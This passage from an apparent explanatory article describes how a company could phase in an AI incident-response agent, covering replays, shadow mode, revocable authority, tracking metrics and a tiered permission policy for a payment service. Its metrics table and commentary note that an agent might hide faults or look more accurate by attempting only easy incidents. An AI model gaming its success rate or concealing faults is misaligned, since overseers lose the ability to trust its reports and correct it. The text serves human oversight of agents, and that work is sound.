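A company can test how well an agent works before giving it write access by running a replay, in which the agent investigates past incidents using the telemetry available at the time. The team has to hide the postmortems and later chat messages, because they contain the answer. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the agent with simple rules and with what engineers did, and counting how often it declines to answer. Google runs tests like these every night on a changing set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release a new version of an agent.

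The next stage is shadow mode, in which the agent works on live incidents without write access. Tane suggests a similar first step, in which the team gives an agent read access and points it at the noisiest alert, the one everybody acknowledges without reading. For two weeks, engineers count how often they reached a conclusion that the agent hadn't. This takes little effort, but nearly all of those alerts are likely to be false alarms. If the alert goes off 40 times and only one is real, an agent that always answers "false alarm" will be right 39 times. The team would learn more by including several kinds of alert and some staged faults.

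For an agent's first real changes, Zhao and colleagues advise choosing an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Frequency matters because a team needs many attempts to judge the failure rate. An agent that fails 5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 59 attempts without a failure, so a team that wants to be fairly confident the rate is below 5% needs about 60 attempts with no failures. At 12 attempts a month, that would take five months.

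The agent's authority should also be revocable. Zhao and colleagues would return the agent to read-only work if its unsupported actions increase or the telemetry it relies on changes. It would then have to pass replays and limited trials again before regaining authority. They also recommend replaying typical failures after any update to the model, its tools or its stored knowledge.

If a company withdraws the agent's authority, its engineers suddenly have to handle the agent's incidents again. At the shop, a team that has been leading four incidents a month would have to lead 36 more. If the engineers are out of practice, managers will be tempted to leave a failing agent in place. Drills therefore help the company stay able to withdraw authority, as well as to cope with an outage of the agent.

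### What a team could track

| Measure | What a bad result may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to diagnose staged faults without the agent | Skill or knowledge of the system is fading | Some scenarios are harder than others |
| Share of planted wrong diagnoses that engineers reject | Engineers are accepting advice without checking it | Engineers may be more suspicious during a test |
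| Share of the agent's proposals that engineers override | A rise suggests the agent is getting worse | A fall may mean better proposals or less careful review |
| Rollbacks of the agent's changes, and repairs it repeats within two days | The agent is making poor repairs or hiding faults | Harm that nobody notices doesn't count |
| Share of eligible incidents the agent attempts and resolves | The agent is less useful than its success rate suggests | Incidents may have become harder |
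| Time from handover to a correct explanation | The agent's accounts are unclear or late | Only the hardest incidents reach people |
| Months since each engineer last led an incident or drill | Practice is uneven | Leading an easy incident teaches little |

Overrides are the easiest of these measures to misread, because they can fall when the agent improves or when engineers review its work carelessly. Planting wrong diagnoses and measuring the share that engineers reject can help show which has happened.

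The fifth measure counts eligible incidents because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, an agent can appear more accurate by attempting only easy ones. Recovery times need separating because a single average could hide longer recoveries from complex incidents. Kalache predicts that agents will shorten the average incident while complex ones take much longer.

Asking engineers isn't enough to find out whether the agent saves time. In Salter's article, John Allspaw, also of Adaptive Capacity Labs, cites a 2025 experiment by the research group METR in which developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

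### A policy for the payment service

The shop could assign four actions to four different levels of authority.

| Action | Agent's authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the payment servers, one at a time | Alone, but only once in 48 hours | Restarts are frequent and low-risk, but repeated ones can hide a fault |
| Roll back the latest release | With an engineer's approval | A rollback is usually reversible, but it can remove a security fix or clash with a newer database structure |
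| Change the database schema (the structure of its tables) | Read-only investigation | A change can lock a table and stop payments, and rolling back the code won't undo it |
| Delete customer data | Advice only | Nobody may be able to recover the data |

Before a restart, the agent's tool saves a copy of the server's memory and a list of waiting requests, so the restart doesn't destroy evidence. Software outside the model enforces the 48-hour limit.

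For a rollback, the agent prepares the request and shows which changes it would remove. Rollbacks should be rare enough for engineers to read each request properly. If nobody answers within five minutes, the request goes to a second engineer. Glean, which sells workplace AI software, describes an on-call assistant that also escalates unanswered proposals and never approves them automatically. The existing deployment software can still stop a bad canary release automatically.

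For a schema change, the agent can measure the table and find which services use it. The agent works on a copy of the database so that its queries don't slow down payments. An engineer then writes the change, and a colleague reviews it.

AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a guide to controlling coding agents, recommends human approval for irreversible actions. The shop's rule for deletion is stricter because, as Grigorev's case suggests, a tired engineer can approve a request in one second. The shop's agent has no credential that can delete data and can only explain the written procedure. Two engineers carry out the procedure by hand after checking that a backup exists outside the system.

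In the slow-checkout incident, the agent would restart the payment service on the first evening without waking anyone. When the cache filled again the next day, the 48-hour limit would stop a second restart, and the agent would page the engineer with the saved memory showing what had filled up. Customers would have two slow evenings, but the leak couldn't stay hidden for weeks.

In the connection-pool incident, the agent would restart the service at minute 3 and page the engineer at minute 7. The pools would stay at 20 connections each, so the order service would keep working, but payments would keep timing out until the engineer found the slow query or approved a rollback. If most of the shop's connection shortages came from ordinary rushes of customers, that delay would be hard to justify. The shop could then let the agent enlarge the pools once, to at most 35 connections per server, which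 would leave the order service the 150 connections it needs.
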